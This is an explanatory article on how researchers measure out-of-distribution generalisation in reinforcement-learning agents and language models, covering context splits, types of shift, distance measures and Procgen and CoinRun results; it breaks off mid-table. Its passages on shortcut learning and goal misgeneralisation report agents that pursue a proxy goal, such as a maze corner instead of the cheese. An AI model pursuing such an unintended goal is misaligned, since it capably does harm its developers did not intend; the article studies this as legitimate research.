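# How to measure out-of-distribution generalisation in reinforcement learning and language models

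## What it means to test a model outside its training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on material that differs in kind from its training material. A navigation agent trained only in small mazes shows some of this ability if it can find its way through large ones. So does a language model that gets better at shopping on a simulated website after training on box-pushing puzzles. Researchers measure this ability because developers can seldom train a system on everything it will encounter in use, and because high scores on familiar material have often predicted performance on unfamiliar material poorly.

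Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which consists of observations, permitted actions, dynamics (the rules by which one situation leads to the next) and reward (a number the agent receives for its actions). The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over one attempt, or episode. Many environments include a generator that can produce endless variants, called levels, such as individual maps of a game.

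A language model can also serve as a policy, taking observations as text and producing actions as text, but its training has more stages. A developer first pretrains the network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer then post-trains it, either by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or by reinforcement learning.

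### Two hundred mazes

Suppose a program generates mazes of up to 13 by 13 cells and always puts a piece of cheese in the top right corner. An engineer generates 200 of them and trains an agent to reach the cheese, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Write *p* for the training distribution: all the mazes the program can produce, each with its probability. The 200 mazes are a sample from *p*. Write *q* for a test distribution that differs from *p* in some stated way. If $R(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in maze $c$, the engineer can ask for three different scores:

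$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} R(\pi, c_i), \qquad J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}[R(\pi, c)], \qquad J_q(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}[R(\pi, c)].$$

With this reward, each is simply the share of mazes in which the agent gets the cheese.

$J_{\text{train}}$ evaluates the agent on the same 200 mazes it trained on. For years, this was the usual way to report results in reinforcement learning, even though an agent can do well by memorising 200 routes. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* compares this practice to testing on the training set in supervised learning, where it isn't accepted.

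$J_p$ is measured on new mazes from the same program, so it is an in-distribution test. Even here, agents can score much lower than they did in training. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents on random mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around itself. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents scored 92.1 on those mazes and 68.1 on new ones, a generalisation gap of 24 points. The gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes, so 200 is very few.

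Better optimisation on the training levels would not necessarily help, because the best policy for those levels may not be the best for new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, peeking would have worked better.

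$J_q$ is the out-of-distribution score, and each choice of *q* gives its own score. For example, *q* might contain larger mazes. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) describes an early experiment with all three kinds of material: 1,000 training maps, 1,000 new maps of the same sizes and 1,000 larger maps. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported that an agent trained on 100 mazes of at most 13 by 13 cells, and given a map of each maze, found more than 90% of the targets in mazes larger than any in its training.

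Alternatively, *q* might keep the maze the same size and move the cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

These were different agents, so the two results do not compare one policy with itself. They still suggest that the claim "this agent generalises out of distribution" is incomplete unless it specifies the test distribution *q*. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that no model can cope with test data that bears no resemblance to its training data, and that a single model will struggle to handle even all the solvable shifts at once.

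### A split of contexts

The standard way to formalise this is the contextual Markov decision process. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it with website visitors as the motivating example, since a visitor's age or device affects what they do but does not change during the visit. The definition has a set of contexts $C$, a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a function that maps each context $c$ to a Markov decision process $M(c)$ with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting states. All of these processes share $S$ and $A$.

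*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent form in which the context is part of the state. A full state is a pair $(s, c)$, and any transition that would change $c$ has probability zero, so the context can change only between episodes.

In the maze example, the context could be the seed, the number from which the program builds a maze, or a list of meaningful settings, such as the maze's width and the cheese's position. In a physical simulation, it might include gravity and friction. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses a training distribution and an evaluation distribution over such contexts, with the same reward function in both. The context can also include the goal, in which case the reward varies and the agent usually needs some indication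 of what its goal is.

A train–test split is then a split of contexts. The experimenter picks a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$ from $C$, rescales the probabilities within each so that they sum to one, and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. For example, the usual protocol in Procgen, a suite of generated video games, is to train on 200 seeds and test on the full range. Nearly every test level is new to the agent, but the test is still in-distribution because the 200 seeds are a random sample from that range. Choosing different seeds would not change this, because seeds 201 to 400 do not differ from seeds 1 to 200 in any way that an experimenter could describe. To test a stated shift, the experimenter needs contexts with settings that someone can control.

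For language-model agents, the same idea applies at two levels: tasks and environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used four text environments: WebShop (a simulated store), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (a science laboratory). For an in-domain test, they split the tasks within each environment into training and validation sets. For a cross-domain test, they trained on one environment and tested on the other three.

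### Model, training set and test set

Whether a test is out of distribution depends on what the model trained on. Held-out WebShop tasks are in distribution for an agent that trained on WebShop and out of distribution for one that trained on Sokoban. A score is therefore weak evidence of generalisation when nobody knows the training set. For example, solving 80% of some odd-looking mazes is impressive if the agent's training contained none like them, but it is a mediocre in-distribution result if the training contained thousands.

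Pretraining makes it much harder to tell whether a test falls outside a model's training distribution. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 400 papers on generalisation in language processing and recorded where the distribution shift occurs, which can be between fine-tuning and test, between pretraining and later training, or between pretraining and test. Yu and colleagues conclude that a drop in a pretrained model's score may reflect the distance from the test data to the training and pretraining data combined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

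Even in a careful experiment, an environment called "unseen" may have appeared in an earlier stage of training. Liu and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they could not have measured a drop in its performance there. They therefore made one starting model by giving it 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. They made a second by fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. When either model is later trained on Sokoban and tested on WebShop, WebShop is unseen only in that last stage. The earlier stages matter because Liu and colleagues found that performance on environments in the fine-tuning mix held steady through later reinforcement learning, while performance on environments outside it dropped significantly.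 "Unseen" can reasonably refer to the last stage or to all of them, but readers need to know which stages count as training.

Outsiders mostly have to guess at the pretraining text of a large commercial model, but experimenters can train a model from scratch on text whose contents they know. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typing errors. A character-level model trained only on those stories has almost certainly never encountered a typo, so stories with typos added are out of distribution for it. The drawback is that the conclusion concerns a small model of simple stories.

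### Zero-shot transfer and adaptation

A test also has to specify how much experience the agent may gather before scoring starts. For a zero-shot test, Kirk and colleagues rule out any further training in the test levels and any data from them. Other tests allow some practice, such as the Sonic benchmark, where Cobbe and colleagues report that an agent may train for up to one million time steps on the video game's test levels. A zero-shot score measures how good a policy is before any such practice, while a score after practice also depends on how fast the agent learns, so an agent could easily rank high on one and low on the other.

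Kirk and colleagues give practical reasons to care about the zero-shot score. Even a policy that keeps learning after deployment must perform reasonably well at the start to be deployed safely. And where the stakes are high enough to warrant an expensive audit, each update to the policy may require another.

The boundary between the two is not entirely sharp, because a policy with a memory can adjust within a single episode and still count as zero-shot. Ghosh and colleagues built a small guessing game to show how much this can matter. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its name until it is right, losing a point for each wrong answer. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it misjudged a new picture it kept repeating the same wrong answer. A variant that worked by elimination did equally well in training and better on new pictures.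 Likewise, the mouse in the maze may explore, hit a dead end and turn back during its one scored attempt, but in a zero-shot test it may not use a first attempt to prepare for a second.

### How an agent passes on shared features

A good score on new mazes from *p* shows that the agent has not just memorised its 200 routes, but not that it is looking for cheese. The cheese is in the top right corner of every maze from *p*, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same return, and testing on more mazes from *p* cannot distinguish between them.

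Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position, and test pictures with the same arrangement could not show which it used. When the experimenters changed the positions, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned position.

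A few exceptions in the training set may not be enough to fix this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) considers a training distribution *p* in which a share $\alpha$ of levels separates the true goal from the shortcut, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its expected shortfall under *p* is at most $\alpha$. Real training only gets within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with this policy, and an in-distribution test will barely lower its score, because the test has the same small share of separating levels. Now let *q* be a distribution with a share $\beta$ of separating levels, on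 each of which the policy loses more than $C$. Its expected shortfall under *q* is more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, the expected shortfall is at most 0.01 under *p* but more than 0.9 under *q*.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn. In experiments with standard training on a fixed distribution of mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents kept running to the corner until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a variant where the misleading cue was a dish that usually sat with the cheese, separating the two in 1% of training mazes was enough, so there seems to be no general threshold.

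A low score under *q* can also come from two different failures. The agent may be unable to navigate the new mazes, or it may navigate them well but go to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. They regard the second as potentially more dangerous, since a capable agent can do more harm in pursuit of a wrong goal. The share of cheeses reached can be low in either case, so telling them apart requires a record of where the agent went.

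### The order of work

The experimenter first chooses a shift, such as larger mazes or cheese in a new place, but preferably not both at once if the aim is to learn which one causes trouble. The experimenter then generates test mazes that differ from *p* in that respect and as little as possible in others. Next, the test material has to be checked to make sure it is unseen. For the mouse, this means comparing the test mazes with the list of 200 training mazes. For a pretrained language model, it means looking for contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, which is a far bigger job. Scoring is worthwhile only after this check, and it requires enough episodes to give a steady estimate of $J_q$, with $J_p$ measured alongside it. A success rate of 60% on larger mazes could be good or bad, so the experimenter finally compares it with the same agent's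 rate before training, the rate of an agent with a different training set, and the share of the larger mazes that anyone could solve in the time allowed.

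## Choosing which difference between training and test to measure

An experimenter could test a maze agent on larger mazes, on slippery floors, with a different camera or in another game. The table lists eight common shifts, ordered roughly by how much changes between training and test.

| What is new | Example | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Fresh mazes from the same program | The agent has learned more than a set of routes |
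| Parameter beyond the trained range | A walking robot on ice, after training on rougher floors | Its skill extends past the trained values, at least in that direction |
| Combination of known parts | Large mazes with doors, after small mazes with doors and large ones without | It can use together what it learned separately |
| Length or difficulty | Routes of 30 steps, after routes of at most 20 | It can keep applying a rule for longer than training required |
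| Interface | The same shop with differently worded commands | Its skill does not depend on one format |
| Task family | Maximum-flow problems, after shortest-path problems | It has learned something that the tasks share |
| Environment | Real transit maps, after synthetic mazes | It has learned something useful under other rules and appearances |
| Date | Company accounts from after the training period | It does not depend on facts peculiar to that period |

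A test that changes more is not necessarily harder. *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024) arranged five kinds of shift by difficulty, but you have to run the tests to find out how hard each shift is. The date comes last in the table because nobody controls what changes with it. After a month, a task may be exactly the same, or a new law may have reversed the right answer.

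Testing on a new seed leaves the distribution unchanged, so it serves as the baseline for the other tests. It can be a very weak test. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) compared 100,000 starting states in each of several common control tasks and found extremely little variation in three of them (MountainCar, CartPole and Hopper). Moving the goal can also be a weak test. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if training goals are scattered all over a map, an agent may reach a new one by interpolating between routes it has already learned.

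New interfaces have received less attention. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes: the starting state, the observation, the implementation of the policy (its numerical precision, for example), the dynamics or the reward. None of the studies they selected changes only the observation, which would be the cleanest test of a new interface. *SEVI* (2026), a study of robots that learn in the real world, comes close by using new camera viewpoints in a block-removal task, but it also changes how the blocks are stacked, so either change could cause a failure.

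Changing the whole environment makes failures even harder to explain. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trains vision-language models on synthetic mazes and tests them on real-world maps. Success on the maps is good evidence of a fairly general skill, but a failure could be due to the drawing style, the labels, the longer routes or several other things.

### Fixed, random and extreme settings

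*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic study of shifts in physical parameters. It used three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The fixed version keeps every parameter at its default value. The random version draws each parameter from a range around the default at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws it from just outside that range. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged walking robot, friction is 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either between 0.2 and 0.5 or between 1.1 and 1.4 in the extreme version.

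Training on each of the three versions and testing on all three gives nine success rates, which Packer and colleagues condensed into three numbers. "Default" is the success rate when training and testing on the fixed version, and "interpolation" is the rate when training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three rates: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

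They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two schemes designed for generalisation, each of which runs on top of a standard algorithm. After an initial phase, EPOpt concentrates training on the 10% of episodes with the lowest rewards. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts across episodes, so that it can work out the current parameters as it acts. The RL² agents used recurrent networks, and the others used simple feed-forward ones. The success rates below are percentages averaged over the six tasks.

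| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones. The table supports this overall, but EPOpt with PPO is a clear exception. It beat plain PPO on all three measures because it did better on the three tasks with continuous actions, though it generalised worse on the other three. The remaining specialised agents often failed to learn even the fixed version, so their low extrapolation scores probably reflect trouble with training more than with generalisation.

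The design also limits what the extrapolation score can show. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Some of the decline therefore results from how they chose the ranges. The extreme version moves every varied parameter outside its trained range at once, so worse performance on HalfCheetah could be due to friction, body density, motor power or some combination.

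### New maps and longer paths

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, measured two shifts between training and test separately. They trained small language models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. Each model receives only a start node and an end node, and must write out the moves (north, south, east or west). An answer counts as correct only if it is a shortest path.

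The models first learned which nodes are neighbours by training on random walks over all the maps, including the test maps. They then trained on shortest paths of up to 20 steps on a single map. Tong and colleagues could then test them on a different map with paths of up to 20 steps, or on the same map with longer paths.

On new maps, which had no nodes in common with the training map, the best model solved more than 90% of problems with paths no longer than those in training. Its success rate fell to 77.4% for path lengths of 21 to 30 and 53.0% for 31 to 40. The decline was nearly the same on the training map as on new ones. A report needs both the new-map and long-path results to show that the model learned a rule that works on other maps but fails more often on paths longer than those it trained on.

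One explanation for the decline is that a long path has more places to go wrong. To test this, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two halves, both within the trained length, and gave the model each half as a separate problem. For paths of length 31 to 40, the model solved both halves 79.6% of the time. When it did, it solved the whole path only 58.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for lengths of 21 to 30. Most of the decline therefore came from failing to combine halves that the model could already solve.

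Even a "larger" test problem can differ from the training problems in several ways. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on 4 by 4 grids and tested on routes between opposite edges of a 5 by 5 grid. These routes need four consecutive moves in one direction, which is impossible on the smaller grid, but the distance to the goal stays within the trained range. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that a larger map can be a smaller one padded with empty cells or holes, so it varies map size, distance to the goal and number of turns separately. For mathematics problems, whose difficulty is harder to quantify, Sun, Hu and colleagues built the OMEGA benchmark around three kinds of generalisation, one of which is applying known skills to more complex instances.

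### One model, three verdicts

In the shortest-path study, two shifts led to different conclusions about the same model. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) give a more practical example, with three shifts, in *From Numbers to Judgment*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, to analyse European listed property companies. The five tasks include estimating a rental yield and judging whether a company is at risk of breaching its loan conditions.

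The training data left out some firms, some legal regimes and some later reporting periods, which were kept for testing. Regimes matter because their rules differ. For instance, a French landlord with a certain tax status must pay out most of its recurring income, while some other landlords have no such duty. A model that applies one regime's rule to another regime's firm will get the wrong answer even if it reads every figure correctly.

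The table gives average scores before and after training. The last column divides the gain by the points that the model was missing beforehand.

| Test | Before | After | Gain | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples, same distribution | 72.2 | 84.2 | 12.0 | 43% |
| New firms, known regimes | 67.4 | 82.6 | 15.2 | 47% |
| New regimes | 64.8 | 69.1 | 4.3 | 12% |
| Later periods | 93.1 | 95.6 | 2.5 | 36% |

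The training generalises very well to new firms, where the gain is even larger than the in-distribution gain, but it generalises little to new regimes. The difference is clearest in the loan-condition task, where the score rose from 38.1 to 78.5 on new firms and stayed at 51.7 on new regimes. The gain was smallest on later periods, but the model had only 6.9 points left to gain there, and it gained over a third of them.

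The shifts can't explain all these differences, because the later-period test contains only two of the five tasks. On those two tasks, the average gains are about 5 points for new firms, 4.5 for new regimes and 2.5 for later periods, which is a much narrower spread. The samples are also small, with seven examples per task for new firms and five for new regimes. Taghavi and Bhavani treat changes of less than about 7 points on a single task as only an indication of direction.

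### When the shifted test is easier

A model can even score better out of distribution than in distribution. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned a language model on a simple energy-management problem. At each step the agent either works or charges. Working earns more reward when the agent's energy is high but may use up some of that energy, while charging incurs a small penalty. Each action changes the energy level with probability $p$. The training tasks had $p$ between 0.5 and 1, and the out-of-distribution test had $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

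Zhang and colleagues measured the optimality gap, the share of the best achievable reward that the agent fails to collect. For tasks of 5, 10 and 15 steps, it was 3%, 15% and 15% in distribution, and 0%, 6% and 7% on the shifted tasks. The smaller gaps are not clear evidence of robustness, because Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shifted tasks may be easier. The energy level changes less often when $p$ is low, so an agent that works at the wrong moment is less likely to lose energy as a result. Dividing by the best achievable reward does not correct for this, because it does not account for how easy that reward is to get.

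Scoring a reference model on both sets controls for a difference in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues had two suitable references, a random policy and the same language model without fine-tuning, but they give scores for these only on the in-distribution tasks. There, the untuned model's optimality gap at 15 steps was 43%. If its gap fell to 20% on the shifted tasks, an easier test would roughly account for the fine-tuned model's fall from 15% to 7%. If it stayed at 43%, the case for real robustness would be much stronger.

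No reference is perfect. A random policy may do equally badly on two sets that differ greatly in difficulty for a competent agent, and a pretrained model may happen to have seen more material like one set than the other. A more expensive control avoids comparing two test sets at all. Train model A on the original distribution $p$ and model B, with the same method and budget, on the shifted distribution $q$, then test both on $q$. If $S$ is the score, the cost of having trained on the wrong distribution is

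$$S_B(q) - S_A(q).$$

Since both models take the same test, its difficulty cannot by itself favour either one.

The same study has a more convincing result on a version of the problem with a faulty energy sensor. Fine-tuned models had optimality gaps of about 16% when the sensor was right half the time, 10% when it was right 80% of the time and 9% when it was always right, so a less accurate sensor makes the problem harder. But the model trained at 80% accuracy kept its gap around 10% when tested at 60% and 70%, so an easier test is unlikely to explain its performance.

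### Measuring the distance from training to test

A numerical measure of how far a test is from the training data would put results from different benchmarks on one scale, and developers could use it to predict how a model would do on a new task. Researchers have tried several such measures, and each works in some cases but gives misleading results in others.

**Parameter distance** compares the settings of two tasks, such as their friction or maze width. Under certain conditions, it gives a guarantee. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities change at most in proportion to the distance $d$ between tasks. The return of any fixed policy then changes by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. Suppose a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on the nearest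 training task. On the test task its own return may be lower by $Ld$ and the best possible return higher by $Ld$, so

$$\text{shortfall on the test task} \le \varepsilon + 2Ld.$$

With returns between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $L = 0.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 0.12. With $L = 20$, the limit rises to 4.02, which is uninformative because returns can't differ by more than 1. Mazes often have a large $L$, since one extra wall can block the only route to the cheese. Parameters also come in different units, so there is no natural way to decide whether a 0.3 change in friction is larger than a 250-unit change in body density.

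An alternative is to compare whole distributions. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outcomes, however close those outcomes are. The training and test ranges in the energy problem share no values of $p$, so their distance is 1, the maximum, even though the ranges are adjacent and the test range may have been the easier of the two.

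**Embedding distance** compares inputs by the internal features that a neural network computes from them. *SEVI* uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training average, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. In a USB-plugging task, the distance averaged about 1.2 for ordinary attempts and exceeded 8.5 with distracting objects and different cables. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) uses embeddings to sort mathematics problems by distance from a training set. Embedding distance doesn't require a list of the relevant parameters, but the result depends on what the chosen network represents. A new tablecloth might change the features a lot without affecting the task, and a slightly different plug shape might make the task impossible while barely changing the features.

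Comparing inputs can also miss a shift completely. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its position correctly. After the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera shows a mirror image. The first picture still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the distance between the two distributions of first pictures is zero, even though "left" in the picture now means the agent is on the right.

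**Overlap of parts** is the share of a test item's components that also occur in training. The shortest-path results fit this measure poorly. The model did well on new maps that shared no nodes with the training map, but much worse on long paths made of halves it could usually solve. The measured overlap also depends on which stage of training counts, since the earlier random walks had covered every node on the new maps. In natural language, parts can also differ in form but hardly in meaning. Tong and colleagues observe that holding out "run" is a weak test if the model has trained on "walk".

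**The loss of the starting model** is the most practical measure when nobody knows what the pretraining data contained. The starting model is the model before the training under study. For a test text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its log-perplexity is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

the average negative log-probability that it gives to each next token. A high value means that the text is surprising to the model. But text can be surprising because it is unfamiliar or because nobody could predict it, and a list of random digits will have a high loss no matter how many such lists the model has seen.

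The measure also does not account for what later training will teach. In the shortest-path study, the starting model's lowest loss on a correct answer was higher than the fine-tuned model's highest. The starting model could produce valid walks but never a shortest path, yet fine-tuning it on one map was enough for it to succeed on others.

With so many measures available, researchers can easily find one that fits their results. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026), a study of predicting how road users will move, chose its main distance after checking 20 ways of representing the difference between tasks, and 15 ways of aggregating them, against the outcomes that the distance was meant to explain. The paper describes this search as exploratory. A distance chosen this way needs to be tested on new tasks before anyone relies on it for prediction. For now, distance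 seems most useful when an experimenter varies a single controlled setting, such as path length, and can at least report how quickly the score falls.

### A boundary that moves

Some researchers conclude that "out of distribution" should not be a yes-or-no label. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 argues that generalisation is a continuous spectrum, where a model's performance depends on how far a question lies from what it has seen and how much its developers have optimised it for nearby distributions. Developers can now produce training data to match a description, so a test that was far from the training distribution last year may be well inside it today.

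In the shortest-path study, Tong and colleagues added a few paths of 32 and 34 steps, only about 1% of the training data, and success on 30-step paths rose to nearly 90%. The 30-step test was the same, but its paths were no longer longer than any in training. Adding paths of 22 and 24 steps helped much less, even in larger quantities, and adding paths of 80 steps made the model worse.

The idea is still testable, as long as researchers state how they split the training and test data. In Tong and colleagues' length test, no test path may be shorter than the longest training path. Anyone with the two datasets can check this rule, and the 53.0% remains correct for the model trained without the extra paths. Wibowo and colleagues found that no single method did best under all the shifts they compared, so they similarly ask researchers who claim robustness to name the components and changes they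 tested.

The reply is weaker for a model with unknown pretraining data. Taghavi and Bhavani can verify that their 70 training examples contain no firm from the held-out regimes, but Qwen3.5-9B's pretraining data may have included those firms. Their result still validly tests what reinforcement learning added, because they compare the trained model with the same model before that training. It cannot show how the model would perform on a legal regime absent from all its training data.

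## Building held-out environments for reinforcement-learning policies

After choosing a shift, an experimenter needs environments that contain it. In reinforcement learning, these usually come from a level generator, whose design limits what anyone can test later.

### From generator to test set

One example is CoinRun, a small platform game that OpenAI released in 2018. The character starts at the far left of a level, the only coin is at the far right, and there are obstacles in between. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and a level also ends after 1,000 steps.

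The first step is to write a program that generates a level from a seed. CoinRun's generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so anyone can rerun a test exactly.

Next, the experimenter fixes the training seeds, say 0 to 499, and reserves others for testing. CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds, so a test seed drawn at random from all of them has about a one in 8.6 million chance of being a training seed. Two different seeds may still produce nearly the same level if the generator has little variety, so it is worth comparing the levels as well as the seeds.

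To reserve anything larger, the experimenter needs a generator with a separate input for each setting of interest. If difficulty is an input, they can train on difficulties 1 and 2 and test on 3, although this changes level length and the number of obstacles together. CoinRun had no input for the coin's position, so researchers who later wanted to move the coin had to modify the game. Reserving a rule takes more work, because the game has to make sense both with and without it. Reserving a whole game requires either a second generator or one general enough to produce many games.

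The test levels also have to stay out of model selection. If an engineer tries 50 learning rates and keeps the one with the best test score, the test levels have influenced the policy even though it never trained on them. Engineers usually avoid this by making such choices on a third set of levels, the validation set.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues used CoinRun to measure how performance on new levels depends on the number of training levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a fresh level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The table gives scores averaged over five repetitions, for a small network with three convolutional layers and for a deeper one.

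| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks nearly master those levels and do equally badly on new ones, so a benchmark of that size would not distinguish them. With 500 levels, the deeper network leads by about 10 points.

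The generalisation gap is a poor summary by itself. The small network's gap shrinks from 33 points to under 2, partly because its training score falls by 10 points. At 16,000 levels both networks have tiny gaps, but the deeper network still scores 10 points higher on new levels.

In a harder variant of the game, where the agent has to collect several coins scattered over platforms, the average training reward fell from 14.0 with 100 training levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. The rise is odd because in supervised learning the training score usually gets worse as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues attribute it to the mix of levels in a large set, where an agent can learn skills that help it with other training levels.

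Some earlier benchmarks were variations on a few simple games, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Procgen has 16 games with procedurally generated levels, including CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen levels.

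Measuring how test performance changes with the number of training levels takes a lot of computing power. Training on one game takes about 24 hours of GPU time, so one run of all 16 games at a single set size takes almost 400. For routine use, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* recommends a single set size of 500 levels, followed by zero-shot testing on the full distribution. Agents begin to generalise near 500 levels, which leaves room for a better method to show an improvement. For an easier setting that needs about an eighth of the computing power, the paper recommends 200 levels. A method that helps a lot at 500 levels may make no difference at 10,000, and this protocol would not detect that.

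The experimenters also imitated the older practice of training on a fixed game by having the agent play the levels in the same order every time and return to the first whenever it failed. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, but when they randomised the order, its scores indicated that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Even the full curve measures only in-distribution generalisation. The coin is at the far right on all $2^{32}$ levels, just as the cheese was always in the corner, so the deeper network could have scored 98.3 either by looking for coins or by just running right.

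### Games that nobody could prepare for

Procgen's games are public, so researchers can tune their methods to them, deliberately or not. The organisers of a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference guarded against this by writing four new games and keeping them secret (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents. The organisers ran each finalist's code separately on the 16 public games and the four secret ones, with 8 million steps of experience per game, and tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels. One track allowed unlimited training levels and the other only 200.

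The table gives average scores over all 20 games for four of the ten finalists and the organisers' baseline. Scores are rescaled so that nearly all results fall between 0 and 1.

| Entrant | Unlimited levels (rank) | 200 levels (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.768 (1) | 0.608 (1) |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 (2) | 0.445 (8) |
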